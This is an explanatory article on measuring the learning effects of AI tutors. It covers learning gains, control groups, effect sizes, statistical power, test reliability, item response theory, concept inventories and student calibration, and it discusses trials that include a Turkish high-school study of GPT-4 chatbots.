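# Evaluating AI tutors with learning gains, formative assessment and psychometric tests

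## What a learning gain is and how a trial measures it

An AI tutor is software that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to explain things to a learner, ask questions and give feedback in dialogue. Researchers can evaluate one the way they evaluate any other teaching. They test learners, let them study with the tutor, test them again without it, and compare the results with those of similar learners who studied another way. The learning gain is a learner's score after instruction minus their score before it. Calculating the gain is much easier than working out how much of it the tutor caused.

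A student who answers correctly with a tutor's help may not have learned anything. The student may have understood the method or copied the last line of the chat, and the worksheet would look the same either way. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) distinguishes performance, which an observer can see during practice or right after it and which fluctuates, from learning, the relatively permanent change that lets someone remember the material later and use it elsewhere. In some of the experiments it reviews, the two moved in opposite directions, and students often learned the most in the conditions where they made the most errors during practice. For instance, repeating the same thing over and over usually improves performance within the session, while spreading the practice out usually improves retention.

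Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured assisted performance and learning separately when the help came from AI. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned some of the students to a group that could use ChatGPT and other AI tools. The AI group's essays scored 0.34 standard deviations (SD) higher, where the SD is the usual spread of scores in a group. This difference is nearly useless as a measure of learning because ChatGPT had written some of the text. So the students also took an unassisted test, without AI or any other help, and a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, again unassisted. The AI group scored 0.28 SD higher on the first test, 0.21 SD higher on the second and 0.24 SD higher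 on the second essay.

So the students who used AI do seem to have learned something. But those who had ChatGPT do the writing for them, and who handed in better essays than the control group, showed no such advantage in the essay they wrote alone. They made up 9 percent of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, so this is a hint at most. Researchers also need to check that students take an "unassisted" test without help. Students in the AI group more often admitted to breaking the rules on the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Neither the proctors nor the students reported any rule-breaking a week later.

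### Tutoring before language models

Educational software is much older than ChatGPT. Earlier programs, called intelligent tutoring systems, followed a learner through a problem step by step and drew their hints and feedback from material that experts had prepared. An AI tutor composes its replies as it goes, so it can respond to questions its designers didn't foresee, but it can also state something false or give the full solution to anyone who asks.

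Much of the enthusiasm for machine tutoring goes back to 1984, when Benjamin Bloom reported that tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations (SD), or "two sigma", enough to move an average student above about 98 percent of a conventional class. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, explains that this number came from small experiments by Bloom's doctoral students, in which fourth, fifth and eighth graders had three or four weeks of lessons in probability or cartography. The tutored students also got frequent progress checks with individual feedback, and classes that had those checks without a tutor scored 1.0 SD higher than classes taught by ordinary lectures. Later studies of daily tutoring over a whole school year, which used standardized mathematics tests, found effects one-eighth to one-twentieth the size of Bloom's.

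A 2011 review by the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn lowered expectations. According to the summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, human tutoring beat no tutoring by an average of 0.79 standard deviations. Software that responded to each step of a solution did nearly as well, at 0.76, while software that responded only to final answers averaged 0.31. In slides presenting the review, VanLehn (2012) contrasted these figures with the common belief that more frequent interaction makes tutoring better. Programs that worked in finer detail than single steps, asking about the reasoning behind each one, averaged only 0.40. An AI tutor that only beats no tutoring has therefore done no more than older software could.

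### Three ways to express a gain

A student who scores 40 out of 100 on a pre-test and 70 on a post-test has a raw gain of 70 − 40 = 30 points. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results as raw gains for students who spent an hour preparing for the GRE, an American admission test for graduate school.

Raw gains make a climb from 40 to 70 look twice as good as one from 80 to 95, though the student who began at 80 had only 20 points left to win. The physicist Richard Hake's remedy was to divide by the room available, which gives the normalized gain:

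g = (post − pre) / (maximum − pre)

The student above gained 30 of the 60 points needed for a perfect score, so g = 30/60 = 0.5. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, computed g from class averages in 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. The 14 traditional courses averaged 0.23. The 48 courses in which students worked actively on the ideas and got immediate feedback averaged 0.48. g is attractive because, across these courses, it had almost no correlation with the average pre-test score (+0.02), while raw gain had a correlation of −0.49.

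None of this shows that the teaching method caused the difference. Instructors submitted their own results, which Hake concedes favoured outstanding courses, and teaching methods were not randomly assigned. For individual students, g can also be misleading near the top of the scale, where a drop from 95 to 90 gives a g of −1.

A standardized effect size divides a difference in scores by their standard deviation (SD), which lets researchers compare results from a 100-point algebra test with those from a ten-question quiz on carbon capture. If scores in the student's class have an SD of 20 points, the 30-point gain is 1.5 SD. But that gain may include learning that would have happened without the tutor. For a trial, Kraft defines the effect size as the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the SD. Suppose a tutored class goes from 40 to 70 on average while an untutored class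 goes from 40 to 60. The effect of the tutor is then (70 − 60)/20 = 0.5 SD, a third of the before-and-after gain.

Real data can be more lopsided than that. In Contractor and Reyes, the control students, who had no AI, improved by 1.02 SD from a single half-hour session of reading and writing. AI access added 0.28 SD. A company that tested only its own users could truthfully announce a gain of 1.3 SD.

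A difference expressed in standard deviations also depends on whether they are calculated from individual students or course averages. Hake divides the difference between his two kinds of course by the standard deviation of course averages and gets 1.8. He likens this to the advantage of one-to-one instruction, but course averages vary much less than individual students do, so the two numbers are not in the same unit.

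### Scores that rise without a tutor

Part of the rise between two tests would happen with no teaching at all. Students get used to the format and the timing, and they find out what they got wrong. This is the practice effect, and it can be large. The control group in the trial by Northcutt and colleagues reviewed its marked pre-test for about five minutes and then watched videos that had nothing to do with the GRE. It still gained 7.8 percentage points. Students with AI tutors gained between 12 and 16 points, depending on the model, so something like half to two thirds of their gain would have come anyway. (The researchers also wrote two versions of the test and varied which one came first, so that an easier second test could not pass for learning.)

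Students who score unusually badly on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, an effect called regression to the mean. It happens because test scores depend partly on luck, and students with unusually low scores were, on average, unlucky. Suppose the average on both tests is 60, the spread is the same, and scores on the two correlate at 0.6. Students who scored 40 on the first test will then average 60 + 0.6 × (40 − 60) = 48 on the second. A school that gives these students a tutor and retests them will see an average gain of 8 points even if the tutor has no effect.

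Ceiling effects, by contrast, limit the gain a test can record. A student who gets 26 of 27 questions right on the pre-test can gain at most one question, however good the tutor. Northcutt and colleagues therefore excluded students who got more than 24 right on the pre-test. This keeps the test sensitive, but it leaves the trial with no results for the strongest students.

A control group takes care of most of this, because practice and luck affect both groups alike. Chance can still leave the groups unequal at the start. In the mathematics half of the GRE trial, the students with human tutors happened to average 45 percent on the pre-test and the control students 53 percent. Comparing post-test scores alone would shortchange the human tutors. Comparing raw gains would flatter them, since low scorers tend to drift upward by themselves. Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials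 with baseline and follow up measurements*, recommend fitting an equation instead:

post = constant + a × pre + b × group

Here "group" is 1 for tutored students and 0 for the rest. a measures how strongly the first score predicts the second, and b is the effect of the tutor, the expected difference in second score between a tutored and an untutored student with the same first score.

The adjustment also makes a trial more precise, because it removes variation that the pre-test already explains. In an example from Vickers and Altman, where the two scores correlate at 0.6, a trial that needs 85 participants to compare final scores needs 68 to compare gains and 54 to make the adjusted comparison. (The adjustment removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation, and 85 × (1 − 0.36) is about 54.) Raw gains are less precise than adjusted scores because they contain random error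 from both tests. Kraft cites a study in which measurement error accounted for 17 percent of the variance in test scores and 84 percent of the variance in gains.

### Who gets the tutor, and what the others get

Students who choose to use an AI tutor may be more motivated than those who don't, or more desperate for help, and a pre-test score won't fully capture these differences. A randomized trial assigns students to the tutor by chance, so the groups initially differ only by chance, which statistical methods can account for. When such a trial isn't possible, researchers use quasi-experiments, which estimate the tutor's effect by comparing groups that were not randomly assigned. Researchers must then argue that the groups were comparable.

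Even in a randomized trial, some students never open the tutor. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, about 70 percent of the students allowed to use AI did so. Their 0.28 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, an average over everyone in the AI group, whether or not they used it. If permission to use AI does nothing for students who ignore it, the whole effect comes from the 70 percent who used it, and the effect on them is about 0.28/0.7 = 0.4 SD, close to the paper's own estimate of 0.41. A school deciding whether to pay for a tutor should look at the 0.28 SD, since it can offer the tutor but cannot make students use it. Comparing users with non-users within the AI group would be misleading because it brings back the self-selection that randomization removed.

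Attrition, the loss of participants after assignment, can distort the result in a similar way. If discouraged students drop out of the tutored group before the post-test, those who stay will make the tutor look better than it is. At Middlebury, 97 percent of participants came back for the second session, with no difference between the groups. Northcutt and colleagues discarded 186 AI sessions after assignment because the students had barely taken part, for example by sending fewer than three messages. Such exclusions shift the estimate from the effect on everyone who got the tutor towards the effect on those who engaged with it. When the researchers put 184 of these sessions back, the difference between AI and human tutors changed by only 0.15 percentage points.

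The same software could produce three quite different effect sizes depending on whether the control group spends its time on unrelated videos, usual teaching or a good human tutor. Unrelated videos are the easiest to beat, usual teaching is harder, and a difference of zero against a good human tutor would be an excellent result. The GRE trial had no group that only worked through practice questions, so Northcutt and colleagues cannot separate the effect of talking to the tutor from the effect of doing GRE problems for an hour. Contractor and Reyes capped study time at 35 minutes for everyone, and both groups studied for about the same time. When students instead decide how long to work, the measured effect mixes better studying with longer studying.

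### The smallest effect a trial can detect

A well-run trial can still miss a real effect if too few students take part. The number needed depends on the standard error of the difference between the groups' average scores, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. If scores are expressed in SD units, their variance is 1. When N students are split into two equal groups, each group's average has a variance of 2/N. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/N, so its standard error is 2/√N.

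By convention researchers call a result significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They usually also want an 80 percent chance of getting such a result when the effect is real, and for that the true effect has to sit another 0.84 standard errors further out. The smallest effect they can reliably detect is therefore

(1.96 + 0.84) × 2/√N = 5.6/√N SD

With 1,000 students, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is 0.18 SD. Adjusting for a pre-test that correlates at 0.6 with the post-test multiplies this by √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, which reduces it to 0.14 SD. For the 211 students at Middlebury, the unadjusted figure is 0.39 SD, well above the 0.28 SD effect that Contractor and Reyes found. Adjusting for students' backgrounds helped them detect it, but they were probably also lucky. The effect of 0.21 SD a week later narrowly missed significance.

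Schools seldom let researchers assign pupils individually, because a teacher cannot easily run two different lessons in one room and pupils with the tutor will show it to their neighbours. Trials therefore assign whole classrooms at random, which requires more pupils for the same precision. Pupils in one class share a teacher and often a neighbourhood, so their scores tend to be similar. If each score has variance 1 and the correlation between two pupils in the same class is ρ, the average of m scores from that class has variance (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m, compared with 1/m for independent scores. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect.

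With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.15, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. A thousand pupils in 40 classes provide about as much information as 217 pupils randomized individually. The smallest detectable effect grows by a factor of √4.6, or about 2.1, to 0.38 SD.

| Students in the trial | Smallest detectable effect, students assigned singly | Smallest detectable effect, classes of 25 with ρ = 0.15 |
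|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.40 SD | 0.85 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.18 SD | 0.38 SD |
| 3,000 | 0.10 SD | 0.22 SD |
| 10,000 | 0.06 SD | 0.12 SD |

Bigger classes barely help, because forty classrooms of unlimited size would still leave the detection limit at 0.34 SD. A trial needs more classrooms, or a pre-test that explains much of the difference between them. Grouping pupils reduces precision when they are alike before the trial starts or go through it together. Contractor and Reyes also assigned whole rooms, but students had already been randomly placed in those rooms, which removes most of the problem. It returns when students share a human tutor. In the GRE trial, a small number of tutors taught all 140 human-tutored sessions, so the average for human tutoring is less certain than it would be if the sessions were independent.

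### How large is a large effect

Researchers long relied on a rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, in which an effect of 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft objects that these thresholds rest on a few tightly controlled laboratory experiments from the 1960s, mostly with undergraduates. Education trials produce much smaller effects. The median in the 747 randomized trials he collected is 0.10 SD, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 54th. He proposes calling effects under 0.05 SD small and those above 0.20 SD large, as the Center for Global Development explains.

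The Center for Global Development found a median of 0.10 SD in low- and middle-income countries too. Effects there were almost three times as large in the smallest quarter of studies as in the largest quarter. The formula above partly explains this. For a trial of 200 students to produce a significant result, the estimate has to be nearly 0.3 SD or more, whatever the true effect is, and trials that find nothing are less likely to be published. A large effect from a small trial of an AI tutor is suspect for the same reasons.

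*The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024) pooled 89 randomized trials of tutoring by people and found an average effect of 0.29 SD, down from 0.37 in the earlier working paper. This is the most useful benchmark for an AI tutor, but many of the programs it covers were small. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale* (2024), a meta-analysis of more than 260 trials, found effects a third to a half as large when it focused on trials that resemble large American programs with standardized tests. That reduction would shrink 0.29 SD to between 0.10 and 0.14 SD. Without a pre-test adjustment, researchers would need roughly 1,600 to 3,100 individually assigned students to detect an effect of that size.

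## Tests that separate understanding from correct answers

Enlarging a trial doesn't fix a bad test. Suppose an AI tutor happens to drill students on the ten questions in the post-test. A trial with 10,000 students would measure the benefit very precisely, but it would show only that the students can answer those ten questions.

Testing specialists treat this problem as a question of validity. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American rulebook for test makers, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support what someone wants to conclude from the scores. A test can therefore be valid for one purpose and not another. An algebra test may be fine for placing students in next year's course but poor evidence that a tutor taught them to reason about equations, because students who memorized a procedure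 will pass too.

A test can miss part of what it is supposed to cover, such as when a physics exam includes calculations but no explanations. It can also measure a skill it isn't meant to. Students who spend eight weeks typing to a chatbot get a lot of reading practice, so if the mathematics post-test consists of wordy problems, some of their gain may come from better reading.

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) describes reliability as how consistent scores are when the measurement is repeated, for example with other questions or on another day. A student's "true score" is the average over many such repetitions. The reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. Researchers often report a version called coefficient alpha because they can calculate it from a single sitting. But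 a single sitting can't show how a student's scores vary from day to day, so alpha will usually be too high for a study that tests students weeks apart.

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, points out that test-taking skill raises a student's score every time. It therefore counts as part of the true score and does not reduce reliability.

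### One student's gain and a group's gain

If reliability is the share of variance that is real, then 1 − reliability is the share that is error. Multiplying by the total variance and taking the square root gives the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between a student's score and true score:

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

If a test has a standard deviation of 20 points and a reliability of 0.84, its standard error of measurement is 20 × √(1 − 0.84) = 8 points. A student whose true score is 60 will then score between 52 and 68 about two times out of three.

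The error variances of the two tests add, so a gain has a standard error of √(8² + 8²) = 11.3 points. A student who goes from 40 to 60 has gained 20/11.3 = 1.8 standard errors, less than the usual threshold of 1.96. *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* explains that medical researchers use the same ratio, called the reliable change index, to judge whether a patient has changed. On this test, a student would have to gain more than 22 points for us to be reasonably sure they had improved.

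In a group of 100 students, lucky and unlucky errors mostly cancel, and the measurement error in the average gain falls to 11.3/√100 = 1.1 points. Students also differ in how much they learn, so the full uncertainty is larger. If the two tests correlate at 0.6, individual gains have an SD of about 18 points and the average of 100 gains has a standard error of 1.8 points. An average gain of 20 points would be 11 standard errors from zero.

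Measurement error matters for tutoring products that report each pupil's progress to teachers. Harvill's rule of thumb for moderately difficult tests puts the standard error of measurement at about 0.45 times the square root of the number of questions, which is two questions on a 20-question quiz. A pupil would need to get six more questions right the second time for the change to be distinguishable from measurement error.

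Measurement error shrinks effect sizes in group comparisons. It widens the spread of scores, and researchers divide by that spread, so the observed effect equals the true effect multiplied by √reliability. A tutor that raises true scores by 0.25 SD will show an effect of only 0.20 SD on a test with a reliability of 0.64. Two trials of the same tutor can therefore produce different effect sizes just because one used a shorter, less reliable test.

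### Putting two tests on one scale

Errors that affect everyone in the same direction never cancel. If the post-test is harder than the pre-test, every student's gain is too small. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each question ("item") separately from the ability of each student. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

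Here θ is the student's ability, on a scale where analysts usually set the average to 0 and the SD to 1. The question's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, and a student whose ability equals b has an even chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

For a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a student at θ = −0.5 has a probability of 1/(1 + exp(1.5)) = 0.18 of answering correctly, and a student at θ = 1.5 has a probability of 0.82. With a = 0.5, their probabilities would be 0.38 and 0.62, so the question would be much less useful for telling which student knows more. The simpler Rasch model gives all questions the same a. Other versions add a minimum probability, since even a student who knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory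 with Item Response Theory* (2010) estimates that minimum for each question of a well-known physics test.

Questions that appear on two tests can be used to put both sets of results on one scale. Suppose a pre-test and a post-test share eight questions, and each test is analysed separately. The average difficulty of the eight questions is 0.3 above the average student's ability on the pre-test and 0.1 below it on the post-test. The questions are the same, so the average student's ability must have risen by 0.4, and the analyst can shift the post-test results by that amount. This assumes that the spread of abilities hasn't changed. The method fails if students remember the shared questions or a tutor has gone over them, because the questions then become easier without any general gain in ability.

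IRT can also reverse a comparison of raw gains. On a test whose questions all have the same difficulty and a = 1, a student who goes from 40 to 70 percent correct has raised θ by 1.25, while one who goes from 80 to 95 percent has raised it by 1.56, so the student with the smaller raw gain has improved more. This conclusion depends on how well the formula describes the students' answers.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) used IRT in this way in a trial in mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and put the scores from before and after the trial on a common scale, without knowing which students had used the AI. The groups could have been compared without IRT, because both took the same final test and its difficulty was the same for everyone. The common scale is needed to measure how much either group improved during the trial.

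### When one question goes the other way

An AI tutor might teach mechanics well but explain friction wrongly. Its students could then do better on 28 of 30 test questions and worse on the two about friction. Their average score would still rise, so the total score would not reveal the problem.

According to *Examining DIF in the Context of CDMs When the Q-Matrix Is Misspecified*, a question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when two people of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose the friction question has a difficulty of 0.5 for untutored students and 1.0 for tutored ones, with a discrimination (a) of 1.5 for both. Among students with an ability (θ) of 0.5, half of the untutored will get it right, compared with 32 percent of the tutored.

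Test developers normally look for DIF between girls and boys, or between native and non-native speakers, and treat it as a defect. *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)* describes how its developers checked for DIF so that they could remove the questions that showed it. Someone evaluating a tutor should keep such questions, because a question that works differently for tutored students may be the most important result of the trial. Medical researchers already analyse trials question by question. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) models the answers to individual questions on depression questionnaires, so that a drug's effect can vary from one question to the next.

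A question can be flagged even when tutoring has harmed nobody, though. Suppose the tutor raises general ability by 0.3 but never mentions friction. An untutored student with an even chance of answering the friction question correctly would be expected to reach 61 percent after tutoring. If tutored students stay at 50 percent, the question will show DIF. To find harm, researchers also have to check whether tutored students' raw percentage of correct answers is lower than the control group's.

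Detecting a drop in scores on a single question takes a lot of students. With 500 in each group, the smallest drop a trial can reliably detect is about 9 percentage points. Checking 30 questions at the usual significance level will also produce one or two false alarms on average. It helps to write several questions on each concept students might get wrong, and to name those concepts before the trial starts.

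### Wrong answers that mean something

All of this still treats an answer as simply right or wrong, but some wrong answers come from a misconception, a stable wrong idea that leads a student to make the same kind of error repeatedly. A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test built to find such ideas. *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015) explains that the questions in these tests are extensively researched and that most of the wrong options come from beliefs students commonly hold. The Force Concept Inventory (FCI), which covers basic Newtonian mechanics, is among the best known, and many of the physics courses in Hake's comparison used it.

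Here is an invented question in the same style. A small car rolls into a heavier parked truck. What is true of the forces during the collision?

| Answer | What it suggests about the student |
|---|---|
| The truck exerts the larger force | Believes that greater mass means greater force |
| The car exerts the larger force | Believes that the more active object exerts more force |
| The car exerts a force on the truck, but the truck exerts none on the car | Believes that obstacles exert no force |
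| The two forces are equal | Correct, by Newton's third law |

*Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis* (2019) lists these wrong ideas among those behind the wrong options in the FCI. If the truck had been moving and the car parked, a student who thought the heavier object exerts more force and a student who thought the more active object does would both have chosen the truck, and their answers wouldn't have shown which idea each held.

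Suppose that 60 percent of students get this question right in each of two classes. In one class the other 40 percent all choose the truck, and in the other their answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. The scores are identical, but the students who answered wrong in the first class probably share a misconception about mass, while those in the second are mostly guessing. A teacher would respond differently to each class, which is why single diagnostic questions like this can be useful during a course. Some software also uses a stream of answers to keep a running estimate of what each learner knows, which is called knowledge tracing.

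The wrong ideas may be less stable than the table suggests. The 2019 paper cites an analysis in which students' choices of related wrong options on three FCI questions had correlations above 0.25. That is more than chance, but with correlations of this size, many students could still be applying an idea to one question and not to the next.

A student can choose the right answer without understanding why it is right. They may remember the words "equal and opposite" from a chat without knowing what they apply to, or may think the forces are equal only because the car's speed happened to make up for the truck's weight. Two-tier questions address this by having students choose a reason after they choose an answer. This also makes guessing much less likely to succeed, since with four options in each tier, the chance of getting both right by luck is one in 16.

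*Evaluating item difficulty patterns for assessing student misconceptions in science* warns that two-tier questions cannot distinguish a misconception from a simple lack of knowledge, because students who don't know the answer must still pick a reason. A recent pharmacology test, described in *Development and Validation of Pharmacology Concept Inventory for Concept‐Based Learning*, includes an "unsure" option in the first tier to reduce forced guesses. Students then explain their choice in their own words, which is more informative but requires someone to read the explanations.

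Good questions of this kind take a lot of time and money to develop. The pharmacology team collected misconceptions from quizzes and an earlier question bank before writing the wrong options. The Swiss mechanics test had already been through one stage of checks when its developers gave the 22 remaining questions to 239 students to decide which to drop. Few trials of AI tutors have the time or money for that. Using a published test takes less of both, but a language model may well have seen the questions and answers in its training data, and could end up teaching to the test without anyone intending it.

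### Asking students how sure they are

An easier way to separate misconceptions from gaps in knowledge is to ask students to rate their confidence in each answer. *How Well Do High-Achieving Undergraduate Students Understand School Algebra?* treats a confident wrong answer as a probable misconception and a low-confidence answer, even a correct one, as a probable gap. The difference matters for teaching because misconceptions are generally harder to correct than gaps are to fill.

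*The interrelationship between confidence and correctness in a multiple-choice assessment* reports on a class of 29 students who answered 537 of 580 questions correctly. The researchers classified 12 of the 43 wrong answers, from nine students, as misconceptions. The strongest students tended to be unsure when they were wrong. The overall score of about 93 percent does not show any of this. However, the classification is rough, because a confident wrong answer can also come from misreading the question.

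The simplest summary of a student's confidence is the calibration bias:

bias = mean confidence − accuracy

A student who is 80 percent confident on average but gets 60 percent right has a bias of +20 points, which indicates overconfidence. A bias of zero doesn't show that a student knows which answers to check. A student who gets 60 percent right can have zero bias by writing "60 percent" next to every answer. A student who is far too sure about friction and far too unsure about everything else can also end up near zero.

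Resolution measures whether the student is more often right when more confident, which bias does not capture. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and resolution is the squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged over all the answers. The Brier score combines bias and resolution, and lower scores are better. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where confidence runs from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

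Consider three students who each get six out of ten questions right:

| Stated confidence | Bias | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | +20 points | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on five questions (all right), 30% on the other five (one right) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The third student is the only one who knows what to revise.

Some researchers include confidence in the test score. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* introduces a score of this type for medical diagnosis, to distinguish confident errors from missing concepts. Some scoring rules, however, reward students for overstating their confidence. Suppose students gain their stated confidence in points for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one. A student who thinks an answer is 60 percent likely to be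 right expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points for each point of confidence, so does best by claiming to be certain. The Brier score removes this incentive. The same student would have an expected penalty of 0.40 for claiming certainty and 0.24, the lowest possible, for honestly reporting 60 percent.

*Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari et al., 2026) measured calibration in a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. One group practised without AI, a second used a chatbot freely, and a third got training and rules for using the same chatbot to understand the reasoning. After each topic, students rated their understanding from 1 to 10. The researchers multiplied this rating by ten and subtracted the student's score on an unassisted quiz. On the last topic, the students without AI overrated themselves by 17 points, the free users underrated themselves by 14, and the trained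 users were off by 1.

Free use of a chatbot did not make these students overconfident. They rated themselves fairly modestly, but their self-ratings were a poor guide to which of them had learned the most. The correlation between their final self-rating and their exam score was only 0.25, compared with 0.75 for students without AI and 0.90 for the trained group. I would not rely on any of these numbers.

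Only 37 students remained in the analysis. The researchers had not assigned them to groups at random, and they moved four students between the chatbot groups based on how those students had used the chatbot.

A student who rates their understanding 7 out of 10 isn't necessarily predicting a score of 70 percent, so nobody knows what rating a perfectly calibrated student should have given. Asking for the probability that a particular answer is right avoids this problem. The results are still noisy, because students mean different things by "80 percent" and a short test gives a poor estimate of accuracy. For a student who gets 60 percent right on 20 questions, the accuracy alone has a standard error of 11 points, so even if their average confidence is 20 points above their accuracy, the gap could be mostly luck. Like learning gains, calibration is much easier to measure for groups than for individual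 students.

Asking students to rate their confidence may also change what they learn. They may go back and check an answer, or notice a gap and read up on it. If the tutor's software asks for ratings during practice and the control group's worksheets don't, a trial will mix the effects of the tutor and the ratings. Researchers can ask both groups for ratings, or ask only a random part of each group and see whether the ratings make a difference.

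### Testing later and on something new

Students can do well on an immediate post-test and soon forget the material, so a good trial tests them again after a delay. Amanlou and colleagues gave a final exam two weeks after the last quiz. The trained chatbot users had scored 23 points higher than the students without AI on that quiz. They scored 14 points higher on the exam, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbot users forgot more, because the exam covered the whole course and the quiz covered only its last topic.

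Delayed tests have their own complications. Students may keep studying between the two tests, and those who did badly on the first have the most reason to. Taking a test also helps people remember its content, so the first post-test can raise scores on the second. One remedy is to use some of the questions, or test some of the students, only at the later date.

Transfer tests use problems that students did not practise. After lessons on colliding vehicles, a near-transfer question might be about two skaters pushing off from each other, and a far-transfer question about why a rocket accelerates in empty space. A student who has only memorized a solution should fail both.

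Researchers have no agreed way to measure how far a problem is from what a student practised. The rocket problem is new to one student but familiar to another who has read about spaceflight. This distance is even harder to measure with AI tutors, because each conversation is different and a student may have already asked about rockets. Researchers would have to search the chat logs to know whether a question was new.

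Most transfer tests cut students off from books, feedback and any chance to try again. In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued that such tests overlook how well earlier learning has prepared people to learn something new. In one study they described, fifth graders and college students both produced poor plans for saving bald eagles from extinction. But when asked what they wanted to find out, the fifth graders mostly asked about individual eagles, while the college students asked about ecosystems and the eagles' place in them. The plans hadn't shown that the college students were much better prepared to learn the subject.

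A trial of an AI tutor could also test whether tutoring helps students learn new material. Half of the tutored students and half of the untutored students, chosen at random, would read a short text on a new topic before everyone answered questions about it. Suppose both groups get 40 percent right without the text, but with it the tutored students get 70 percent and the untutored students 50. An ordinary transfer test, which provides no text, would show no effect, although the tutored students gained three times as much from reading it. The text must be the same for everyone who receives it and must not contain the answers. If students could use the AI tutor instead of the text, it would again be hard to separate what they had learned from what the tutor had written for them.

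## Turkish high schools: better practice scores and worse exam scores

In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey took part in a mathematics experiment. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, scored the students' practice work, gave them an unassisted exam straight afterwards, and asked them how much they thought they had learned. Each of these measures, taken alone, would have led to a different conclusion about the AI.

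The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes across grades 9 to 11, and included about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already covered and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Only the practice period differed. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. The other classes also had laptops with one of two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base worked much like ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor withheld answers and gave hints based on teachers' notes.

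The school places students in classes at random, except for honours classes, which the main analysis excludes. The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups, using a program that balanced students' characteristics within the limits of the timetable and the 52 available laptops. The main analysis covers 839 students: 320 in the control group, 242 with GPT Base and 277 with GPT Tutor. Independent graders marked both the practice work and the exams. Both marks counted towards students' grades, so students with GPT Base had good reason to copy its answers.

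The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes the instructions for both chatbots. GPT Base had short instructions to tutor the student through the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. A student who asked for the answer would usually get one. The instructions for GPT Tutor fill a page for each problem. For one practice problem, finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the teachers' notes give the answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the steps, and a mistake to watch for, taking the slope to be 2 without rearranging the equation. GPT Tutor had to ask what the student had tried before helping, start with the smallest useful hint, and never give the full solution, but it could tell students whether their answers were right.

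Teachers wrote a similar practice problem for every exam problem. In one practice problem, dividing A by 6 gives B with a remainder of 5, dividing B by 5 leaves a remainder of 4, and students have to find the remainder when A is divided by 15. Since A = 6B + 5 and B = 5k + 4 for some whole number k, A = 30k + 29, and the remainder is 14. The exam version is about cookies in packages and uses 9, 8 and 18 in place of 6, 5 and 15, but the same steps solve it. Students who had understood the practice problem would have had a good chance on the exam.

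### Points, percentages and standard deviations

Control students averaged 28.4 points out of 100 on the practice problems and 32.1 on the exam. The table shows how much the other two groups' scores differed from theirs.

| Measure | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score, with AI | +13.7 points (+48%, +0.48 SD) | +36.1 points (+127%, +1.26 SD) |
| Exam score, without AI | −5.4 points (−17%, −0.19 SD) | −0.4 points (−1%, −0.01 SD) |
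| Own rating of how much they learned | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Own rating of how well they did on the exam | No significant difference | Significantly higher |

The 17 percent loss in exam scores is relative to the control group's average, which was low. The loss was 5.4 points, or about a fifth of one problem on a four-problem exam. On an easier exam with an average of 80, the same 5.4-point loss would be only 7 percent.

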